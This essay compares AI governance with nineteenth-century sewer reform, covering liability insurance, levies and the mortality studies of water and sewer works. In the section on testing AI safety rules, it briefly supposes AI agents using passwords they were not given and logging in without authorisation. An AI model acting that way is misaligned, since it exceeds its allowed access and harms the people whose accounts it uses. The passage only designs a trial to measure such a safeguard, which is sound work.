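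A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it has too little financial reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that developers be required to carry liability insurance. He also wanted courts to award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose one in 1,000 such accidents causes $1 trillion of harm that nobody can pay for. Adding $1 billion to the damages in each of the others would make developers take that risk into account beforehand.

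Courts would have no agreed way to estimate that one in 1,000. Insurers may also refuse to sell the policies. A US law of 1957 partly addresses this second problem for nuclear power by requiring the owner of a nuclear power station to buy a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every US reactor contribute, which gives each of them a reason to care about the others' safety. Their liability is capped, though, and a similar AI scheme would leave the public to bear any loss above the cap. No insurance scheme would help if people had permanently lost control to an AI system.

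### A substitute for the thirty-year loan

In AI safety, the counterpart of a sewer is the lasting ability to examine one model after another. This takes trained staff, secure computers, incident records and test methods that people keep improving. A model itself is a poor comparison, because its developer will replace it within months and nobody would lend against it for 30 years. A developer's income is also poor security for a loan, because customers can quickly switch to a rival and no law requires them to keep paying.

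Most of that cost is salaries and computing, which recur every year, so an institute needs a reliable income more than a large loan. An endowment would provide that income, but at a return of 3 per cent after inflation, £50 million a year needs a fund of about £1.7 billion. A levy fixed in law for ten years or more would need no such sum at the start, and would let an institute hire people on long contracts.

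The levy should also keep raising money if any one company fails, as the rates did when a family moved away. A charge on sales would be harder to escape than one on data centres, even though data centres, like houses, are large, fixed and valuable. A developer can build its next data centre abroad, but it cannot serve European or American customers without selling in those markets.

Some duties are tied to a particular model. Someone has to keep its weights secure and watch for misuse for as long as people can use it, even if the developer goes bankrupt. A government could require a deposit before release and return it when the developer retires the model safely, much as the United States makes nuclear plant owners set aside money for dismantling their plants. A deposit cannot help with models whose weights anyone can download.

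Governments could also offer guarantees, as Disraeli did in 1858, but the terms matter. His guarantee helped a public body borrow cheaply for works it would own. By contrast, a private company owns the Tideway tunnel, London's new sewer along the Thames, which cost about £4.5 billion. Daunton points out that the state has guaranteed investors against the tunnel's worst risks, while households pay for it through a surcharge on their bills. If a government backed AI insurers in this way, taxpayers would carry the largest losses while developers kept the profits, unless developers paid a realistic price for the guarantee.

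## How many lives the works saved, and how long they took

Ratepayers spent thirty years or more repaying sewer loans because reformers had promised that fewer people would die. In England and Wales the crude death rate fell from 22 per 1,000 in 1851 to 18 in 1900, while the value of towns' outstanding loans rose more than eightfold. But wages rose and diets improved over the same years, so these two trends alone do not show that the works saved lives.

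### McKeown's case for better food

Thomas McKeown, a professor of social medicine in Birmingham, became the best-known sceptic in the 1960s and 1970s. He argued by elimination:

1. He sorted the fall in deaths after 1850 by cause. Most of it came from airborne diseases, and tuberculosis alone accounted for nearly half.
2. Doctors had no effective drug against tuberculosis until the 1940s, so medicine could not explain the fall.
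3. Sewers and clean water do not stop an infection that spreads through coughing.
4. That left better food, which he thought had made people more resistant to disease.

McKeown had little direct evidence for the last step. The historian Simon Szreter challenged it in 1988 by looking at the airborne diseases separately. Tuberculosis deaths fell, but deaths from bronchitis and pneumonia rose for much of the period. If better food had strengthened people against infection in general, both should have fallen. With the airborne diseases separated, Szreter wrote, "the classic sanitation diseases come to the fore" (quoted in Chapman, 2018, *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861-1900*). He gave much of the credit to town councils, which improved water, removed waste and regulated food markets.

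The third step also has a weakness, because someone who survives typhoid may be too weak to survive pneumonia. Gallardo-Albarrán cites a study of Chicago in which four to seven people died of other causes for every additional typhoid death. In a study of more than a hundred Japanese cities, the estimate was about one. Even at the lower figure, counting only waterborne deaths misses about half the benefit of clean water.

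### How economists estimate the effect

Since the mid-2000s economists have tried to measure the effect directly, by comparing towns that built works at different times. A typical regression looks like this:

ln(M) = a + b₁W + b₂S + b₃(W × S) + cX + town effect + year effect + error

M is the death rate in one town in one year. W is 0 until the town improves its water and 1 afterwards, and S is the same for sewers. W × S equals 1 only when a town has both, so b₃ shows whether the two together do more than their separate effects would suggest. X covers other factors that change over time, such as crowding. The town effect accounts for lasting differences between towns, and the year effect accounts for anything that affects every town at once, such as a hot summer.

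Suppose infant mortality, the number of babies per 1,000 births who die before their first birthday, falls from 200 to 140 in a town that opens a waterworks. In a similar town without one, it falls from 200 to 180. The first town's rate is now 70 per cent of what it was, and the second's is 90 per cent. Since 0.7 / 0.9 is 0.78, the estimated effect of the waterworks in the regression is a 22 per cent fall in infant mortality.

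Because the equation uses logarithms, a coefficient b means a proportional change of e^b − 1. A coefficient of −0.43 therefore means about 35 per cent fewer deaths, since e^(−0.43) is about 0.65.

The method fails if towns built their works just when their death rates were about to change for some other reason. But local quarrels often decided the date. Frankfurt had a plan for sewers in 1839, but opponents who wanted a more complete system persuaded the council to cut off the money. Work began in 1867 and finished in 1896, according to *Sanitary infrastructures and the decline of mortality in Germany, 1877-1913* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2018). In Germany and Sweden, towns did not have unusually high death rates in the five years before they got piped water.

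Another problem is that the studies compare towns that built late with towns that built early. If deaths in an early town are still falling because more houses join its pipes every year, the comparison understates the late town's improvement. In theory, this can make a helpful measure look harmful. Gallardo-Albarrán notes that the studies he reviews do not correct for it.

### Estimates for England and Wales

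Chapman claimed the largest effect for public works. He matched the loans of about 900 town councils to deaths in about 630 registration districts for each decade from 1861 to 1900. Comparing each district with itself over time, he found that investment explained about 30 per cent of the fall in mortality.

He thought this estimate was too low, because unhealthy towns had the most reason to invest. He therefore used each district's investment in the previous decade to predict its current investment, which raised the estimate to between 54 and 60 per cent.

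Past investment is a doubtful instrument, as Chapman acknowledges, because a sewer built in the 1870s still saved lives in the 1880s, and a council that built early may also have inspected housing more carefully. Reassuringly, he found no link between investment and deaths from violence or childbirth, which sewers should not affect, or deaths in the rural parts of the same districts. Investment explained roughly all of the decline in waterborne deaths after 1871 and up to 30 per cent of the decline in airborne ones. The 60 per cent figure is best read as an upper estimate, since it depends on the weakest assumption.

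Loans are also an awkward measure of sewers, because a town that has repaid half its debt still has the whole sewer, and one that borrows to buy a water company hasn't laid any new pipe. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2023), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, instead added up what towns spent on building, separately for water and sewers. They also used death and spending figures for exactly the same areas, which Chapman could not do.

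They found that investment in water was associated with falling deaths among infants and young children from 1845 to 1884. After 1880, water had a much smaller and less certain effect, while sewers were clearly linked to lower mortality at all ages. Gallardo-Albarrán reports that water explains about 40 per cent of the earlier fall in infant mortality, but warns that the rate fell little in some of these towns. If a town's rate fell from 160 to 150 deaths per 1,000 babies, water would account for four of the ten deaths avoided per 1,000.

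Infant mortality in England and Wales was still around 150 per 1,000 in the 1890s, about the same as in the 1860s, and it fell quickly only after 1900. Clean water had greatly reduced cholera and typhoid by then, but babies could still catch diarrhoea from unwashed hands or from food contaminated by flies from open privies. These infections spread most in hot summers, and the 1890s had several.

### The argument over American filters

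The most influential American study had serious errors, which other researchers found more than a decade later. Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The role of public health improvements in health advances*, studied 13 cities between 1900 and 1936. Their coefficient for the effect of water filters on infant mortality was −0.43, which corresponds to the 35 per cent fall in the earlier example. They credited filtration and chlorination together with 43 per cent of the fall in deaths at all ages and 74 per cent of the fall in infant deaths.

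The economist Claudia Goldin noticed the first mistake, which was that Cutler and Miller had divided a change in logarithms by a change in percentages. They explain in an *Erratum* that the combined coefficient for infants, −0.46, means a fall of 37 per cent. Infant mortality fell by 62 per cent overall, so clean water's share was 37/62, or 59 per cent. The correction for deaths at all ages was small, from 43 to 41 per cent.

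The second set of mistakes was worse. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, went back to the original records with Cutler and Miller's data and code. Their summary for the Cato Institute, *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2019), reports that 79 of the 410 counts of infant deaths were wrong. Some were typing errors, such as 865 deaths in Milwaukee in 1926 instead of 856, but the damaging ones came from a faulty calculation for nine cities that reported deaths separately by race.

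Cutler and Miller (2020), in *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"*, accepted these corrections, which alone cut the infant coefficient from −0.43 to −0.13, but still disagreed with Anderson and colleagues about dates. Philadelphia opened its filter plants one by one between 1902 and 1909, and the largest came last. Anderson and colleagues dated the change to 1906, while Cutler and Miller had used 1908 and now prefer 1909. With Anderson and colleagues' dates, the coefficient is −0.05, which chance could easily explain. With the same dates, it is −0.15 if a city that filtered its water for part of a year is counted as filtering for the whole year. Gallardo-Albarrán estimates that Anderson and colleagues' corrections to deaths and dates together reduce the original coefficient by more than 90 per cent.

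The result for deaths at all ages held up better, and Cutler and Miller still credit clean water with 38 per cent of that decline. But it depends on estimates of each city's population between censuses, a problem Farr had also faced in the 1840s. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used official death rates, which assumed that cities kept growing as they had before 1910. Anderson and colleagues, whose 2022 reply to Cutler and Miller is devoted to this issue, drew a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 census counts. Their method seems better because it uses the 1920 count, which officials did not have when they published the rates. It reduces the filter coefficient from −0.13 to −0.08, which would explain only about a quarter of the decline.

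Anderson and colleagues studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. They found that water filters reduced infant mortality by 11 to 12 per cent, but they found no clear benefit from chlorination, sewage treatment or limits on bacteria in milk.

This does not show that sewers were useless. Anderson and colleagues could test only treatment plants because, as they note in a 2019 draft, *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, every large American city already had sewers by the early 1900s. Treating a city's sewage also mainly protects the towns downstream, so the city's own death rate is a poor measure of the benefit.

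### Why water and sewers work better together

Providing only clean water or only sewers may save few lives, because the other route of infection stays open. A family with a clean tap can still carry infection from an overflowing privy to the kitchen, and a family with a good sewer can still drink from a polluted well.

The clearest figures come from Massachusetts, where Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin studied towns from 1880 to 1920. Gallardo-Albarrán reports their coefficients for infant mortality. The coefficient was 0.04 for safe water alone, which indicates no benefit, and −0.09 for sewers alone. Having both added a further −0.18, for a total of −0.23, or about 21 per cent fewer infant deaths.

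German cities followed a similar pattern. Better water alone explained 11 per cent of the fall in infant mortality between 1877 and 1913, according to Gallardo Albarrán, while water and sewers together explained 24 per cent. For deaths at all ages, the shares were 7 and 19 per cent. Deaths from tuberculosis and pneumonia did not change when the works opened, as one would expect if the works caused the improvement. This lack of change also limits how far the Chicago finding applies elsewhere.

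In *Public water and sewerage investments and the urban mortality decline in Sweden*, Helgertz and Önnerfors (2019) found that water, sewers or both reduced waterborne deaths by 9 per cent and infant deaths by 6 per cent. Towns that added them one at a time seemed to gain more from having both. But studies of Switzerland and Finland did not find this extra gain, so it may depend on how crowded and polluted a town already was.

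| Study | Place and period | Works | Fall in infant mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Miller, as first published | 13 US cities, 1900–1936 | Filters | 35% |
| Cutler and Miller, corrected | The same cities | Filters | 5% to 14%, depending on the dates |
| Anderson and colleagues | 25 US cities, 1900–1940 | Filters | 11% to 12% |
| Alsan and Goldin | Massachusetts, 1880–1920 | Safe water and sewers | 21% |
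| Gallardo-Albarrán | German cities, 1877–1913 | Water and sewers | 10% |
| Helgertz and Önnerfors | Swedish towns, 1875–1930 | Water, sewers or both | 6% |
| Peltola and Saaritsa | Finnish towns, 1870–1938 | Piped water, chlorine and sewers | 27% |

Gallardo-Albarrán sums up this literature as showing that infant mortality fell by about 10 to 30 per cent after a town got its works. The Swedish figure of 6 per cent lies below this range because he used a larger estimate, about 16 per cent, from another part of the same study. The percentage drop after a town got its works is different from the works' share of the whole decline. In Germany, infant mortality fell by almost half, so a drop of 10 per cent was nearly a quarter of the decline.

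In a town of 50,000 people with 1,500 births a year and infant mortality of 150 per 1,000, 225 babies died each year. A fall of 10 to 30 per cent would have saved between 22 and 68 of them, as well as some older children and adults. McKeown was right that other causes also contributed, since most of these estimates leave more than half of the decline unexplained, but he underestimated the effect of sanitary works.

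### Sixty years of building

A town that put off its works for twenty years would have lost between 450 and 1,350 babies it could have saved, and many towns waited longer. In 1885, 64 per cent of the towns Chapman studied had debt for sewers and 40 per cent had debt for water. By 1903, more than half a century after the first Public Health Act, those shares had risen to only 80 and 55 per cent.

These percentages are based only on council loans, so a town that bought its water from a private company can appear to have no waterworks. This is partly why waterworks were far more common than council loans for them.

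Gallardo-Albarrán has collected figures for other countries. The English and Welsh towns in this table had more than 10,000 people and the others more than 15,000:

| Country | Waterworks, 1870 | 1880 | 1890 | 1900 | Sewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | No figure | 95% | No figure | No figure | 95% (1911) |
| United States | 49% | 78% | 99% | No figure | 71% (1909) |
| Germany | 13% | 42% | 70% | 92% | 91% (1904) |
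| Netherlands | 6% | 17% | 66% | 91% | 49% (1915) |

The American figure for sewers is probably too low, because the survey behind it left out cities with fewer than 30,000 people.

Cities often took decades to get the full benefit of a waterworks. Berlin needed about four decades to connect nearly all its buildings. Tokyo opened its waterworks in 1898, but much of the benefit came in the 1920s and 1930s, when more homes got taps. London's companies took until the early twentieth century to replace a few hours of water a day with a constant supply, and that change explains 20 to 30 per cent of the fall in waterborne deaths there between 1860 and 1910. Some works also did harm, as in the many American towns that connected houses with lead pipes, which poisoned the water and raised infant mortality.

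Germany's record makes it harder to credit British law with the building of British sewers. In the early 1870s German reformers asked for local health boards with fixed duties. The government refused because such boards would have reduced the power of the individual states, and instead set up an Imperial Health Authority that could only give advice. Coverage in German towns still rose from 13 to 92 per cent in thirty years. The United States had no national law requiring waterworks either.

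Both countries started later, so they could copy designs that already worked. From the 1880s their engineers also knew what a filter had to remove. Compulsion may have mattered most in the small, poor British towns that were the last to build, but these mortality studies do not test that, because they measure the effect of pipes and sewers whether or not a law required them.

### What would show that an AI safety rule works

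Similarly, evidence that an AI safeguard prevents harm is not evidence that a law requiring it would, because companies might have adopted the safeguard anyway or might comply only on paper. By contrast, the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat tested a rule directly.

Suppose a rule requires an AI agent to get a person's approval before using a password it was not given for the task. A developer could introduce the rule for a random half of its business customers and count unauthorised logins in each group. If unauthorised logins happen in 2 of every 1,000 tasks and the rule halves that rate, the developer needs about 23,500 independent tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company whose agents perform millions of tasks could do this in days. If the starting rate is one in a million, each group needs about 47 million tasks.

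An equivalent of Chapman's check on deaths from violence is to measure how often the agent makes arithmetic mistakes, which a rule about passwords should not change. If those mistakes also become rarer, the two groups probably differ in some other way, perhaps because one got a newer model.

Testing one safeguard at a time could miss its value, as a study of clean water without sewers might have done in Massachusetts. Filters that block dangerous requests do little good if a thief can copy the model's weights and run them without the filters, and securing the weights does not stop a customer from misusing the model. A trial would need some groups with both safeguards to measure their combined effect.

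Outsiders also need the data to find errors. Anderson and colleagues could correct a famous result because Cutler and Miller shared their files and the death counts were in public volumes. An AI company's record of what its agents did is usually private, so an error like the one in those 79 infant death counts could last until the company chose to look for it.

None of this works for a catastrophe that has never happened. A trial can show that a rule reduces unauthorised logins, but someone still has to argue that the rule would make a disaster less likely.

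### Why a fifty-year rollout is no model for AI

A fifth of the towns in Chapman's study still had no sewer loan in 1903, 55 years after the first Public Health Act. A town's first sewer still worked if it opened as late as 1900, because cholera and typhoid spread in the same way as in 1848. An AI rule that arrives late may apply to systems that nobody uses any more. If a new generation of models appears every six months, 55 years would cover 110 generations.

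The slow pace helped researchers, though not residents, because towns built their works at different times and economists could compare towns that had them with towns that didn't. A law that binds every AI developer on the same day allows no such comparison. Regulators could make a limited comparison possible by randomly assigning groups to start dates a few weeks apart. This would delay protection for some users, so it makes sense when a rule's benefit is uncertain, but not when the rule fixes a known, serious problem.

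### The danger of arguing from one success

People remember sanitary reform because it worked, so it is a biased sample of one. Someone arguing the opposite could cite examples from the same period, such as the flushing of London's cesspools into the Thames or American health departments' decades of fumigation.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, avoids some of this by comparing four technologies and including failures. Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly succeeded. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. In the 1970s, scientists agreed to pause some genetic engineering experiments until they had safety rules, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with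 edited genomes, whose creation breached his country's regulations.

US export restrictions on strong encryption show how a safety rule can make people less safe. Because of the restrictions, software makers built in a weaker option for foreign customers. Determined users abroad got strong encryption anyway, and the weak option left security holes that people were still finding in 2015.

Vermeer's explanation is that governments can control physical things much more easily than information. Inspectors can track uranium, but they cannot easily stop people from copying software. By this test sewers are unusually easy to regulate, since a town cannot hide them or move them abroad. The sanitary comparison therefore fits data centres better than model weights. Vermeer also thinks rules last only when the people bound by them broadly agree on the risk, and in 2024 he saw no such agreement about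 AI. That condition seems too strict for the British case, where many ratepayers fought the sewers and still had to pay for them. Vermeer quotes the researcher Matthijs Maas's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half", and does not claim that his own four cases settle anything.

A fatal accident can lead to a good safety rule, but it also gives experts with a commercial interest a chance to propose a bad one. Both happened with electricity, which spread through cities in the same decades as sewers. In October 1889 a live wire killed a repairman, John Feeks, above a busy Manhattan street in front of a crowd. After a public outcry, New York cut down dangerous overhead wires and put more of them underground. Burying or insulating the wires was sensible whether cities adopted alternating or direct current, because high voltage can kill with either. Thomas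 Edison, whose company sold direct current, told the public that burying the wires would only move the deaths indoors, and that he would prefer to ban alternating current altogether.

Fire insurers wrote some of the first American wiring rules in 1881, long before most governments did, and an early national code followed in 1897. In Britain the law came first and probably delayed electric light. An Act of 1882 let town councils buy out an electricity company's local works after 21 years. Public ownership had helped Manchester get clean water, but investors disliked the Act's terms, and few companies built anything until Parliament doubled the period in 1888. Cheap gas and unreliable early equipment also put them off.
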